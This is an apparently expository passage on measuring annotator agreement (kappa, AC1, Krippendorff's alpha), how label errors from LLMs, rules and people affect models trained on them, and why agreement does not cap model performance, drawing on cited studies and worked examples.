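The labelers agreed on 940 of the 1,000 messages. Under kappa, the estimated chance agreement is 905 messages, so they reached 35 of the 95 possible agreements beyond chance. Under AC1, the estimate is only 95 messages, so they reached 845 of the possible 905.

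The gap arises because spam is rare. If the labelers still agreed on 94% of the messages but each marked 500 as spam, both coefficients would be 0.88. As spam becomes rarer, kappa falls and AC1 rises. Kappa showed the same effect when two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes, 52 of them "yes", and kappa was 0.18. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) rebalanced the 53 agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", and kappa rose to 0.77.

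Artstein and Poesio show why this drop is reasonable. When one class is rare, kappa is close to the share of one labeler's rare labels that the other labeler also assigned. In the spam table, that share is 20 of 50, or 40%, and kappa is 0.37. This number matters to a team that wants to find spam, because labelers easily agree on ordinary mail.

Agreement on the rare class has little effect on AC1. In a comparison of psychiatric diagnoses, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013) found that AC1 stayed close to percent agreement whatever the prevalence. Suppose labeler A stopped reading the messages and marked every one "not spam". A would agree with B on 95% of the messages. Kappa would drop to 0, but AC1 would rise slightly, to 0.95.

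Kappa is imprecise when a sample contains very few items of one class. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues had three people judge whether each of 100 Danish test questions required knowledge specific to a culture or region. The majority said yes for 97. All three agreed on 84, and AC1 was 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.51). The interval is so wide because kappa depended on a handful of questions. A sample like this can't show whether annotators can tell the two classes apart. Including a larger share of questions that don't require such knowledge would test that better than using another coefficient.

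### When kappa implies accuracy

Kappa converts directly into accuracy in one special case. Suppose the two classes are equally common, both labelers have the same accuracy a on each class, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a² + (1 − a)² of the items. Chance agreement is 0.5, so

κ = (a² + (1 − a)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (2a − 1)²

Setting the two accuracies equal in the agreement identity and solving for the shared accuracy a gives a = (1 + √κ)/2. A kappa of 0.8 implies an accuracy of about 95%, 0.67 about 91%, and even 0.4 about 82%.

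The result depends on every condition. If the accuracies may differ, a kappa of 0.8 could also come from one perfect labeler and one that is 90% accurate. If the classes are unequal, the formula can underestimate the labelers' accuracy. Two independent labelers that are 95% accurate on each class have a kappa of 0.81 when half the items are positive, but 0.45 when 5% are.

Shared errors do the most damage, because they make bad labelers look good. If the errors have correlation φ, both labelers are right on a² + φa(1 − a) of the items and both are wrong on (1 − a)² + φa(1 − a), which gives

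κ = (2a − 1)² + 4a(1 − a)φ

The two labelers that used the same word list were each 80% accurate and agreed on 90% of the examples, so their kappa is 0.8. Their accuracy contributes 0.36 of this, and the correlation of 0.69 between their errors contributes the other 0.44. If we assumed their errors were independent, we would estimate their accuracy at 95%. With a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel of LLM annotators, the same two labelers would have a kappa of 0.61 and an estimated accuracy of 89% under the same assumption.

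Low agreement can also understate how trustworthy the labels are when annotators do agree. Artstein and Poesio describe an investor who consults an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one. The two seldom agree because they have opposite biases, but when both recommend buying a share, their advice is more trustworthy than the same advice from two optimists.

### Where 0.67 and 0.8 come from

Many projects treat a kappa of 0.8 as the threshold for good labels and 0.67 as the minimum. Both numbers come from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories by hand. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the argument for 0.8 to page 147 of a 1980 textbook by Klaus Krippendorff. He remarked that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be statistically insignificant when the reliability of the coding is below 0.8.

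Carletta's 1996 article brought the rule into computational linguistics. It reported that content analysts considered values above 0.8 good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 enough for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff had been discussing alpha, but Carletta applied the rule to kappa-like measures in general. According to Artstein and Poesio, the original description of the 0.67 boundary was "highly tentative and cautious", and Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which a kappa of 0.65 is "substantial".

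Krippendorff also required that the disagreement be random noise. A pattern in the disagreement could create or strengthen a correlation that does not exist in the texts, so he advised analysts to look for such patterns. Reidsma and Carletta note that computational linguists adopted the threshold but rarely followed this advice. They add that the threshold was about correlations, while computational linguists mostly use labels to train classifiers, which disagreement affects differently.

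A threshold also means little if you don't know which coefficient it applies to. The labelers in the spam table meet the 0.8 threshold on AC1 but miss the 0.67 threshold on kappa.

### Agreement between people

High agreement between people is evidence that the labelling instructions are clear enough for different readers to apply them the same way. For this inference, Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, require that the labelers work independently and follow fixed written instructions. Long-standing colleagues may agree because they know the project's aims, and labelers who discuss hard cases no longer provide separate evidence. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that tight deadlines can also raise agreement, because hurried people rely on the same superficial cues.

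Annotators can agree and still be wrong because they share a prejudice, just as a rule can be consistent and wrong. Low agreement can come from careless work, vague instructions, or items that reasonable people read differently. The wording of the instructions can also affect agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier research in which paraphrased guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

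### Agreement between a person and a model

If the person's labels are gold labels, agreement with them measures the model's accuracy, *a*. With two balanced classes, kappa is then 2*a* − 1, so a kappa of 0.8 means an accuracy of 90%.

If the person makes mistakes, kappa reflects both their errors and the model's. A perfect model also gets a kappa of 0.8 against a person who is 90% accurate, and a model can score higher only by repeating some of the person's mistakes. We therefore can't tell from a low kappa which of the two is wrong.

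Carletta argued that when novices follow an expert's instructions, their agreement with the expert measures how well the instructions convey what the expert had in mind. A prompt is also a set of instructions, so a low kappa between an LLM and the researcher who wrote the prompt may be due to a fault in the prompt.

### Agreement between models

LLMs can agree because they share errors, which is why Kohli's nine models counted as only about two independent votes. They can also agree because they all default to the same label when a case is hard.

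*MultiSoc-4D* documents this second effect. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all labelled the same fifth of a collection of more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. The prompt told them to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when they were unsure. The study reports how often all four agreed on each label:

| Question | Common label | All four agreed | Rare label | All four agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
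|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Neutral | 70% | Negative | 10% | 0.56 |
| Hateful | No | 95% | Yes | 1% | 0.39 |
| Sarcastic | No | 96% | Yes | 0% | −0.001 |

Agreement beyond chance was lower for rarer labels. On sarcasm, the models agreed about as often as if they had assigned "Yes" at random at the same low rate, and when one of them marked a comment as sarcastic, the other three almost never did. Percent agreement and AC1 would still be high, with AC1 above 0.95.

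Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because four labelers that nearly always answer "No" will nearly always agree on "No". Agreement also depends on more than frequency. All four models agreed on 30% of the comments about technology, which were rare, but on only 9% of those about national affairs, which were much more common. Technology is probably easier to recognise.

People also labelled 500 of the comments under the same instructions, marking 46 as hateful and 35 as sarcastic. On average, the models missed 80% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones, so their near-unanimous "No" was often wrong for the comments people had marked. Gemini found sarcasm in only two comments. Claude differed from the other three models, marking 33 comments as sarcastic and 231 as negative in sentiment, while people marked 90 as negative. A shared tendency to label cautiously therefore explains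 the agreement among the other three models better than the agreement among all four.

### Agreement between repeated runs

In *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff ranks a labeler's agreement with itself as the weakest evidence of reliability, agreement between different labelers as stronger, and agreement with a trusted standard as the strongest.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured all three on the same 3,000 tweets. Seven LLMs labelled each tweet for offensive language and hate speech three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs used the same definitions but varied whether the model answered both questions together, the order of the questions, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

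- The median kappa between repeated runs of one model with one design was 0.91.
- Between two designs with the same model, it was 0.76.
- Between a model and the majority of human annotators, it was 0.54.

All seven models showed this order. Depending on the model and design, the estimated share of hate speech in the same tweets ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. For offensive language, the margin of error on a prevalence estimate from one setup is about 1.5 percentage points from sampling alone, 1.6 when variation between repeated runs is included, and 12.8 when the choice of design and model is included too. People are also sensitive to design, but less so. Their prevalence estimates had a standard deviation of about 3 points across five versions of the task, compared with nearly 6 across the LLM designs.

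*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that LLM labels were unstable across differently worded prompts with the same meaning. It proposes reporting inter-prompt reliability, the average agreement between pairs of such prompts.

Agreement between repeated runs is not always high. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.39 across five identical runs on 100 samples at a temperature of 0.7 (a higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random). Reiter and colleagues used a temperature of 1, yet most of their models were far more consistent, although the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, fell as low as 0.19. Consistency depends on the task and the model, so a figure from one project doesn't carry over to another.

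### One person over time

People also contradict themselves, although few researchers check. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported *intra-annotator agreement*, which compares a person's labels with their own earlier labels. They then had 16 crowd workers label 200 items from four tasks twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their own label 74% of the time, while two different workers agreed 67% of the time. Earlier annotators had often disagreed on these items, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary data.

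Abercrombie and colleagues suggest reading agreement between annotators together with each annotator's agreement with themselves. If people disagree with one another but repeat their own labels, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. This is plausible, but their test did not confirm it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the agreement rates. The researchers also struggled to agree on the sorting, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

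Models tend to give the same answer twice more often than people do. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each assessed the same 50 research papers twice. People made the same top choice in both rounds 74% of the time, and the model did so 92% of the time.

Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed one expert for longer. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated the work twice at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable between rounds (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels changed much more (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the changes. The changes also followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the expert shifted the start of a label by one step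 between rounds about twice as often as chance would predict.

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each did the task ten times, with label kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets proposes using the contrast with the expert to detect machine-made labels passed off as human, since labels as stable as their boundaries would suggest a model made them. Data from one expert is weak evidence for such a test. The models also repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited weeks or months, so the difference in overall consistency partly reflects that delay.

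## What do errors in machine-made labels do to the model trained on them?

Agreement and the noise rate describe the labels, but a team that labels training data cares about the *downstream model*, the model trained on those labels. The noise rate alone is a poor guide to how good that model will be. A model can learn the right answer from labels that are often wrong if the mistakes cancel out over many similar examples, but if similar examples all carry the same mistake, the model learns it.

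### Random errors average out

Suppose a careless labeler flips 20% of the labels in a spam data set at random. If a message has a true probability p of being spam, the probability that it carries a spam label is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

This is above 50% exactly when p is above 50%. A model that learns the most probable label for each kind of message therefore makes the same predictions as one trained on correct labels. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property *immunity*.

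With two classes, a model can be immune to random label flips at any rate below 50%. With K classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the others, *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that the limit is (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for four classes. At a flip rate of 70% with four classes, the true class still receives 30% of the labels and each wrong class about 23%.

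*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that label errors, even non-random ones, do not change the best classifier as long as the true class remains the most likely label for every example. A labeler can therefore make more mistakes on some kinds of message than on others without changing the best classifier, provided it labels each kind correctly more often than not.

These results assume unlimited data. With limited data, random errors slow learning. In the example, the flips shrink the distance between each message's probability and 50% to 0.6 times what it was. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so classifying a borderline kind of message correctly takes about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many examples. More data does not fix this for some simple models. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 result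 by Long and Servedio, in which random flips leave linear classifiers trained with common loss functions little better than guessing.

Unequal random errors also move the decision boundary. The careless person in the earlier example missed a random 25% of the spam and wrongly marked 5% of other mail as spam. If a message has probability p of being spam, the probability that it is labelled spam is 0.05 + 0.70p, which passes 50% only when p is above about 64%. A model trained on these labels would let through messages that are 50% to 64% likely to be spam. Anyone who knows the transition matrix can correct this by lowering the model's cut-off from 50% to 40%, the value of the formula at p = 0.5.

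### Systematic errors do not

Now suppose a rule marks every message containing the word "invoice" as spam and labels everything else correctly. These messages make up 5% of the mail and none of them are spam, so the rule's noise rate is 5%, a quarter of the careless labeler's.

The table shows the share of messages that a simple hypothetical model gets wrong. The model sorts messages into kinds and gives each kind its most common training label.

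| Training examples of each kind | 20% random flips | "Invoice" rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 5% |

The rule's labels produce a much better model than the random labels when there is one example of each kind, but the random labels produce the better model when there are nine, and the gap widens as the data set grows. Adding a million more messages labelled by the same rule would still leave its model wrong about every invoice.

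A better training method cannot remove this limit in general. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when label errors depend on the example as well as its class, the model's worst-case error has a floor proportional to the noise level. Ordinary training, which ignores the noise, already comes within a constant factor of that floor.

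### The part that more data cannot remove

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, write the error of a model trained on an LLM's labels as a sum of two parts:

E[D(P ‖ P̂)] ≈ D(P ‖ P_S) + E[D(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the true probability of each class for a given text, P_S is the probability the LLM assigns to each class, and P̂ is the probability the trained model predicts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. E is the average over possible training sets. D(P ‖ P_S) stays the same for a given labeler, while the other part shrinks as the number of labels grows.

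The formula measures errors in probabilities, which is stricter than counting wrong answers. After 20% random flips, the fixed part is not zero, because the model learns to be only 80% sure of obvious spam. For accuracy, a simpler bound is more useful:

model's error rate ≤ share of examples whose most likely label is wrong + share on which the model fails to learn the most likely label

For the random flips, the fixed part of this bound is zero. For the invoice rule it is 5%.

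### Experiments with both kinds of error

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested BERT, a small language model that people often adapt to classification. They replaced 70% of the labels in a set of 108,000 English news texts at random, and BERT's accuracy, measured against correct labels, fell by only about 10%. They also used 2,045 short news texts in Hausa, a West African language, labelled by rules based on word lists. For example, a text that named an African country or its capital was labelled "Africa". About half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels.

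The Hausa set is more than 50 times smaller, so the size of the data may explain part of the difference. But the losses during training suggest that the kind of error also matters. The loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC above 0.90 when the errors were random, but much less well when the errors came from the rules, because BERT learned those wrong labels about as fast as the right ones. Four methods for handling noisy labels hardly improved BERT's best accuracy, although one of them used the true transition matrix.

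*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* compares kinds of error more fairly, because it varies them on the same data. The model chooses among options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Trained on all 2,818 examples, it was 86.9% accurate. Replacing 10% of the labels at random had no detectable effect, while replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7 points.

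The study also changed 20% of the labels, always replacing a given option with the one that models trained on the original labels were most inclined to confuse with it. This lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from the same number of random errors. Judging by the study's results for smaller clean sets, training on the 2,818 examples with 20% random errors was about as good as training on 1,000 to 1,400 clean ones. With 20% confusable errors, it was about as good as training on fewer than 600.

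The right label was still the most common one in both cases, so in theory enough data would overcome either kind of error. The confusable errors are harder to overcome because they all give the same wrong option. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the two options being similar. Most settings also had a single training run, and two runs on the same fifth of the data differed by 2.3 points.

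TRIVIA+ does not show the expected difference. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built this data set of questions, source documents and LLM answers, in which human annotators marked whether the documents support each answer. They then made four noisy versions of the training labels:

- an LLM judge's own labels
- the dissenting labels of randomly chosen annotators
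- dissenting labels drawn at random from the whole pool of annotators
- random flips

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version and tested it on the clean labels.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.3 | 72.7% |
| LLM judge | 64.3 | 70.1% |
| Dissenting annotators | 63.8 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels | 63.2 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 63.1 | 73.2% |

Random flips gave the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy. The paper's introduction says that errors tied to the content, as opposed to random ones, hinder detection significantly, but the results section reports no significant difference between the two. The task is hard, with an F1 of only 66.3 even after training on clean labels, so other errors may hide the effect. The noise rates may also differ. The paper gives a rate of 15% for all four versions but also reports that the LLM judge was only 74.9%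 accurate.

### Labels from small LLMs

Lu and Smith used four data sets: film reviews (IMDB), product categories (Ecommerce), political stances (Manifestos) and hateful or offensive tweets (Toxic). Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, labelled the training texts using three examples in the prompt. Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa, a small language model similar to BERT, five times on each set of labels. The table gives its average accuracy on gold labels and, in brackets, the share of test predictions that were the same in all five runs.

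| Data set | Gold labels | 3B model's labels | 7B model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.8% (90%) | 93.3% (90%) | 93.0% (87%) |
| Ecommerce | 96.3% (95%) | 66.1% (70%) | 92.7% (69%) |
| Manifestos | 83.6% (82%) | 66.0% (50%) | 71.5% (30%) |
| Toxic | 91.1% (89%) | 86.9% (47%) | 83.9% (77%) |

The LLM labels worked almost as well as gold labels on film reviews, but not on the other tasks. Using the larger LLM improved results on Ecommerce and Manifestos but worsened them on Toxic. On Manifestos and Toxic, the two data sets with classes of unequal size, the average F1 across classes fell further than accuracy. Lu and Smith read through the mistakes and found that the LLMs and the trained models both did badly on the rarer classes. As they added training data, accuracy levelled off earlier than it did with gold labels, as the decomposition predicts if the LLM's errors are systematic.

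The models were also unstable. When trained on the 7B model's labels for Manifestos, RoBERTa gave the same answer in all five runs for only 30% of the texts, and its answers for the rest varied by chance between runs. Lu and Smith suggest that small changes in the training data cause larger errors where the LLM's labels are furthest from the truth, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous analysis of this.

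Two repairs replaced some of the 7B model's labels with gold labels. The first replaced the labels the LLM was least certain about, as measured by its own probabilities. It did not raise accuracy on any of the three harder data sets, which suggests that the LLM was confident in many of the harmful labels. The second prompted the LLM several times with different examples and replaced the labels that changed between prompts. Accuracy rose to 95.1% on Ecommerce, 81.6% on Manifestos and 89.2% on Toxic, closing 68% to 84% of the gap to training on gold labels. Predictions became about as stable as with gold labels on Ecommerce and Manifestos, but not on Toxic. This repair requires several LLM calls for each text as well as the gold labels.

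### Labels from stronger LLMs

Both Qwen2.5 models were small even for 2024, and Lu and Smith expected their findings to matter less as LLMs improve. Studies from 2026 used much larger annotators, and the gap to correct labels narrowed on some tasks but did not disappear.

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* trains small models on text in which large open-weight LLMs marked the names. The table compares F1 scores.

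| Data set | The LLM itself | Small model, LLM labels | Small model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (biomedical) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

Each small model scored within about three F1 points of the LLM that labelled its training data, and 9 to 17 points below what it could reach with correct labels. The researchers then changed the training to ignore some labels that the partly trained model contradicted, with a separate cut-off for each kind of error. This raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, so most of the gap remained. Which labels were best to ignore depended on the kinds of errors the LLM made. In one version of Wikigold, 64% of the LLM's errors were invented names, and ignoring suspected inventions raised F1 from 60.2 to 64.8.

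The tweet classifiers of Kurniawan and colleagues also inherited the mistakes of the LLM that labelled their training data. The LLM was right about 91% of the tweets it marked as threats (its precision) and found 94% of the real threats (its sensitivity). Classifiers trained on its labels performed almost the same, with a precision of 91% to 93% and a sensitivity of 93% to 94%. Classifiers trained on human labels had a similar sensitivity but a precision of 93% to 97%, so the inherited mistakes were mainly false alarms.

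More LLM labels helped only a little. For one classifier, F1 rose from 92.4 to 93.1 with 7.6 times as many LLM labels, while the smaller number of human labels gave 95.4. For three of the four classifiers, combining the human and LLM labels gave a lower F1 than using the human labels alone.

LLM labels can be better training data than human labels if the human labels are also noisy. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Each human training label came from one crowd worker, and the workers often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49. The test labels came from majority votes. The table shows the average F1 across the two classes.

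| Small model | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| xlm-r-base | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |

The largest set of GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the human training labels, and gave better results for three of the four models. But GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. The error was systematic, with a gap of between 45 and 63 points for every combination of LLM and prompt that the team tried. This error hardly affected the F1 scores because few comments were about border control.

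Some of the other errors came from the prompt. GPT-5.2 marked 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile when the prompt asked a single question, but 34% when it asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. The error that more labels cannot remove therefore depends on the prompt as well as the LLM.

Models trained on LLM labels were also more confident when they were wrong, which made their mistakes harder to spot. The share of errors given a probability above 90% was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2 labels and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight LLM, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence decisions would miss more mistakes with these models.

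Correcting labels before training helps only if the available corrections can fix the errors. *Taurus* (2026) describes a system that uses an LLM to help mark up CT scans. Models trained on labels from the system's basic version performed much worse than models trained on human labels. Reviewing the training labels improved the results on one data set but not on another. In the second set, 13 of the 78 training labels had the scan in the wrong orientation, which none of the available corrections could fix.

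All these comparisons depend on independent test labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) found that models trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher than models trained on human labels at identifying patterns of biased thinking in people's messages. But they tested each model on labels from its own source, so the higher score may only mean that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict, and they call the result indicative. The difference between label sources can be large. On TRIVIA+, one LLM-based detector had an F1 of 69 on the human labels and 93 on the LLM judge's labels.

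### How many hand labels are the rules worth?

Researchers have compared the value of labels made by hand-written rules with that of a small number of hand labels. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collected 22 public data sets with their labelling functions and compared more than 120 variants of methods for learning from them. No model was trained on gold labels, but every data set had a development set of 99 to 12,000 labelled examples. Researchers commonly used such sets to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training.

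In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa directly on the clean development labels of eight of these data sets. It beat every weak-supervision method in almost all cases. When they chose settings with the rules' labels instead of the clean ones, the methods barely improved on the rules. In most of the classification tasks, training on as few as ten clean labels per class worked better than using the same labels to tune a leading weak-supervision method.

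Their experiments also show that a model can partly resist a rule's errors. RoBERTa is pretrained on a large amount of text. Early in training on the rules' labels, its predictions matched the correct labels more closely than they matched the rules' labels, and it learned the rules' mistakes only later. Versions pretrained on thousands of times less text learned the rules' labels first. The advantage depends on stopping training at the right moment, which is hard to find without clean labels.

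Zhu, Shen and colleagues then continued training on a few clean examples. This worked best when the rules had mislabelled about half of those examples, and much less well when the rules had labelled more than 70% of them correctly. For the invoice rule, a hand label on an invoice is more useful than one on a message the rule already labels correctly.

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argued that the older tasks were too easy, with few classes and sometimes badly written rules. They measured the *crossover point*, the number of hand labels at which a model trained on those labels alone performs as well as one trained with the rules too. The crossover point was under 200 for four of six older tasks, but higher for the tasks below.

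| Task | Classes | Crossover point | Labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical relations, original rules | 10 | About 800 | 80 |
| Chemical relations, improved rules | 10 | About 1,600 | 160 |
| Banking questions | 77 | Over 1,000 | Over 13 |
| Product reviews | 31 | Over 1,000 | Over 32 |
| Unfair contract terms | 9 | Over 200 (all available) | Over 22 |

The last column divides the crossover point by the number of classes. On this measure, the two studies seem to disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels for 77 kinds of banking question is only 13 per class, close to the ten in the earlier study. The contract task is a stronger case for rules. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so a random sample of 200 contains few examples of the others. With all 200 labels, the average F1 across classes was 58 with the rules and 35 without them.

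Improving the rules also doubled the crossover point for the chemical task. The team changed some keywords and made seven rules account for the distance between the names of the chemical and the protein, which raised precision from 55% to 63% and lowered coverage from 86% to 81%. Rules can also take less work to adapt than hand labels. Applying English rules to machine translations of Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant gave crossover points above 1,000 without any new rules.

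Both sides of these comparisons used clean labels. For the weakly supervised models, these labels were used to choose when to stop training, and then as additional training data. The people who wrote the rules had also looked at labelled examples first, 250 for the product reviews and 24 for the contract terms. The crossover points therefore measure how much rules add to a given number of hand labels, and give little evidence of how well a model would do with rules alone.

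## Does agreement predict how well the trained model performs?

Agreement tends to be higher on tasks where models do well. It would be useful if agreement predicted a model's performance, because a team can measure it on a small part of its data before training anything. But agreement doesn't limit how well a model can score, although many researchers believe it does. A model can score above 80% even if it was trained on labels from two people who agreed on only 80% of the items.

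### The ceiling claim

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made it their main hypothesis that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on classifier performance. Their 83 annotators labelled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive, with about 15% of the tweets labelled twice. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure both agreement among the annotators and agreement between the classifiers and the annotators.

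| Tweets or comments | Agreement between annotators | Best classifier result |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Facebook comments | 0.673 | 0.562 |
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 |

The Polish classifier's performance stopped improving after 150,000 tweets, just below the annotators' agreement. Mozetič and colleagues concluded that labelling more tweets would not be worthwhile. The English classifier's performance was still well below agreement, so they recommended more labels.

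The Bulgarian and German classifiers both exceeded the agreement between annotators, the supposed upper limit on performance. The researchers argued that agreement below 0.4 is too low to show how hard a task is, which would exclude both cases. But a classifier for tweets about shares also slightly exceeded its annotators' agreement, which was 0.438 and so above that cutoff. On a second measure, a version of F1, the Polish and Slovenian classifiers exceeded agreement too.

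The belief that low agreement makes labels unusable is still common. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, concluded that agreement was too low for human or machine-made labels to be reliable training data for classifiers.

### Why a model can beat agreement

Suppose 60% of people would call a message angry and 40% would call it sad. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A model that always answers "angry" matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. In general, if p(y) is the share of people who choose label y for an item, then

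Σ p(y)² ≤ max p(y) × Σ p(y) = max p(y)

The left side is how often two random people agree, and the right side is how often the best possible model agrees with one of them. The best model therefore agrees with people at least as often as they agree with each other. This is because it always gives the most popular answer, while people sometimes give a less popular one.

A model can also agree with labelers more often than they agree with each other when there is a correct answer and people make mistakes. Two labelers who are each 80% accurate, with independent errors and two equally common classes, agree on 68% of the items. A model that is always correct matches each of them on 80%, and an 85% accurate model with independent errors matches each of them on 71%.

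### Counterexamples and simulations

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the source of the claim that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on machine performance. They found six papers that stated it, some by prominent researchers, but none cited evidence. A professional literature search service could not find a source either.

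Boguslav and Cohen also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings of real trials. The researchers were looking for counterexamples, so the count does not show how often this happens.

The 20 systems that scored above agreement had a median agreement of 0.75, and those that scored below it had a median of 0.76. Their median scores were 0.84 and 0.59, so the two groups performed very differently despite having almost the same agreement. Agreement still correlated with performance, with a rank correlation of 0.81 in the first group, 0.65 in the second and 0.51 overall. These correlations compare different tasks, and tasks that people find easy are probably easier for machines too, so they don't show that raising agreement on one task would improve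 the model trained for it.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim in a simulation. Each item had one feature x, drawn from a normal distribution, and each of two annotators marked the item as positive with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each annotator had a 73% chance of giving a positive label to an item with x = 1, for example. Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of the 1,000 training items. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on the combined training labels and repeated the procedure 100 times.

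On average, the annotators had an F1 score of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.16 against each other, while the model had an F1 score of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.35 against them. On items with x = 1, the model always answers "positive", so it matches each annotator 73% of the time, while the annotators agree with each other 61% of the time.

Agreement and the model's performance had a correlation of 0.48 across the 100 runs. When an annotator happened to give the more probable label to many test items, that annotator matched both the model and the other annotator more often, so both scores rose together. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the model learned more in the runs with higher agreement.

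### When the model falls short

Richie and colleagues then changed the conditions in four ways:

- One annotator was readier than the other to mark items as positive.
- The annotators answered more consistently, which raised kappa to levels common in real projects.
- The annotators used a second feature that the model could not see.
- The model chose its answers partly at random, as the annotators did.

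The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. A systematic difference between the annotators helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In one combination that the researchers considered realistic, the model beat the annotators' agreement even though they had a kappa of 0.61 and the model lacked some information.

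In all eight of its losses, the model could not see the second feature, and in seven it also answered partly at random. Real models often lack information that annotators use, such as the context of a message, which helps explain why so many score below agreement. Because the researchers chose the settings so that the model would sometimes lose, its 46 wins out of 54 do not estimate how often real models win.

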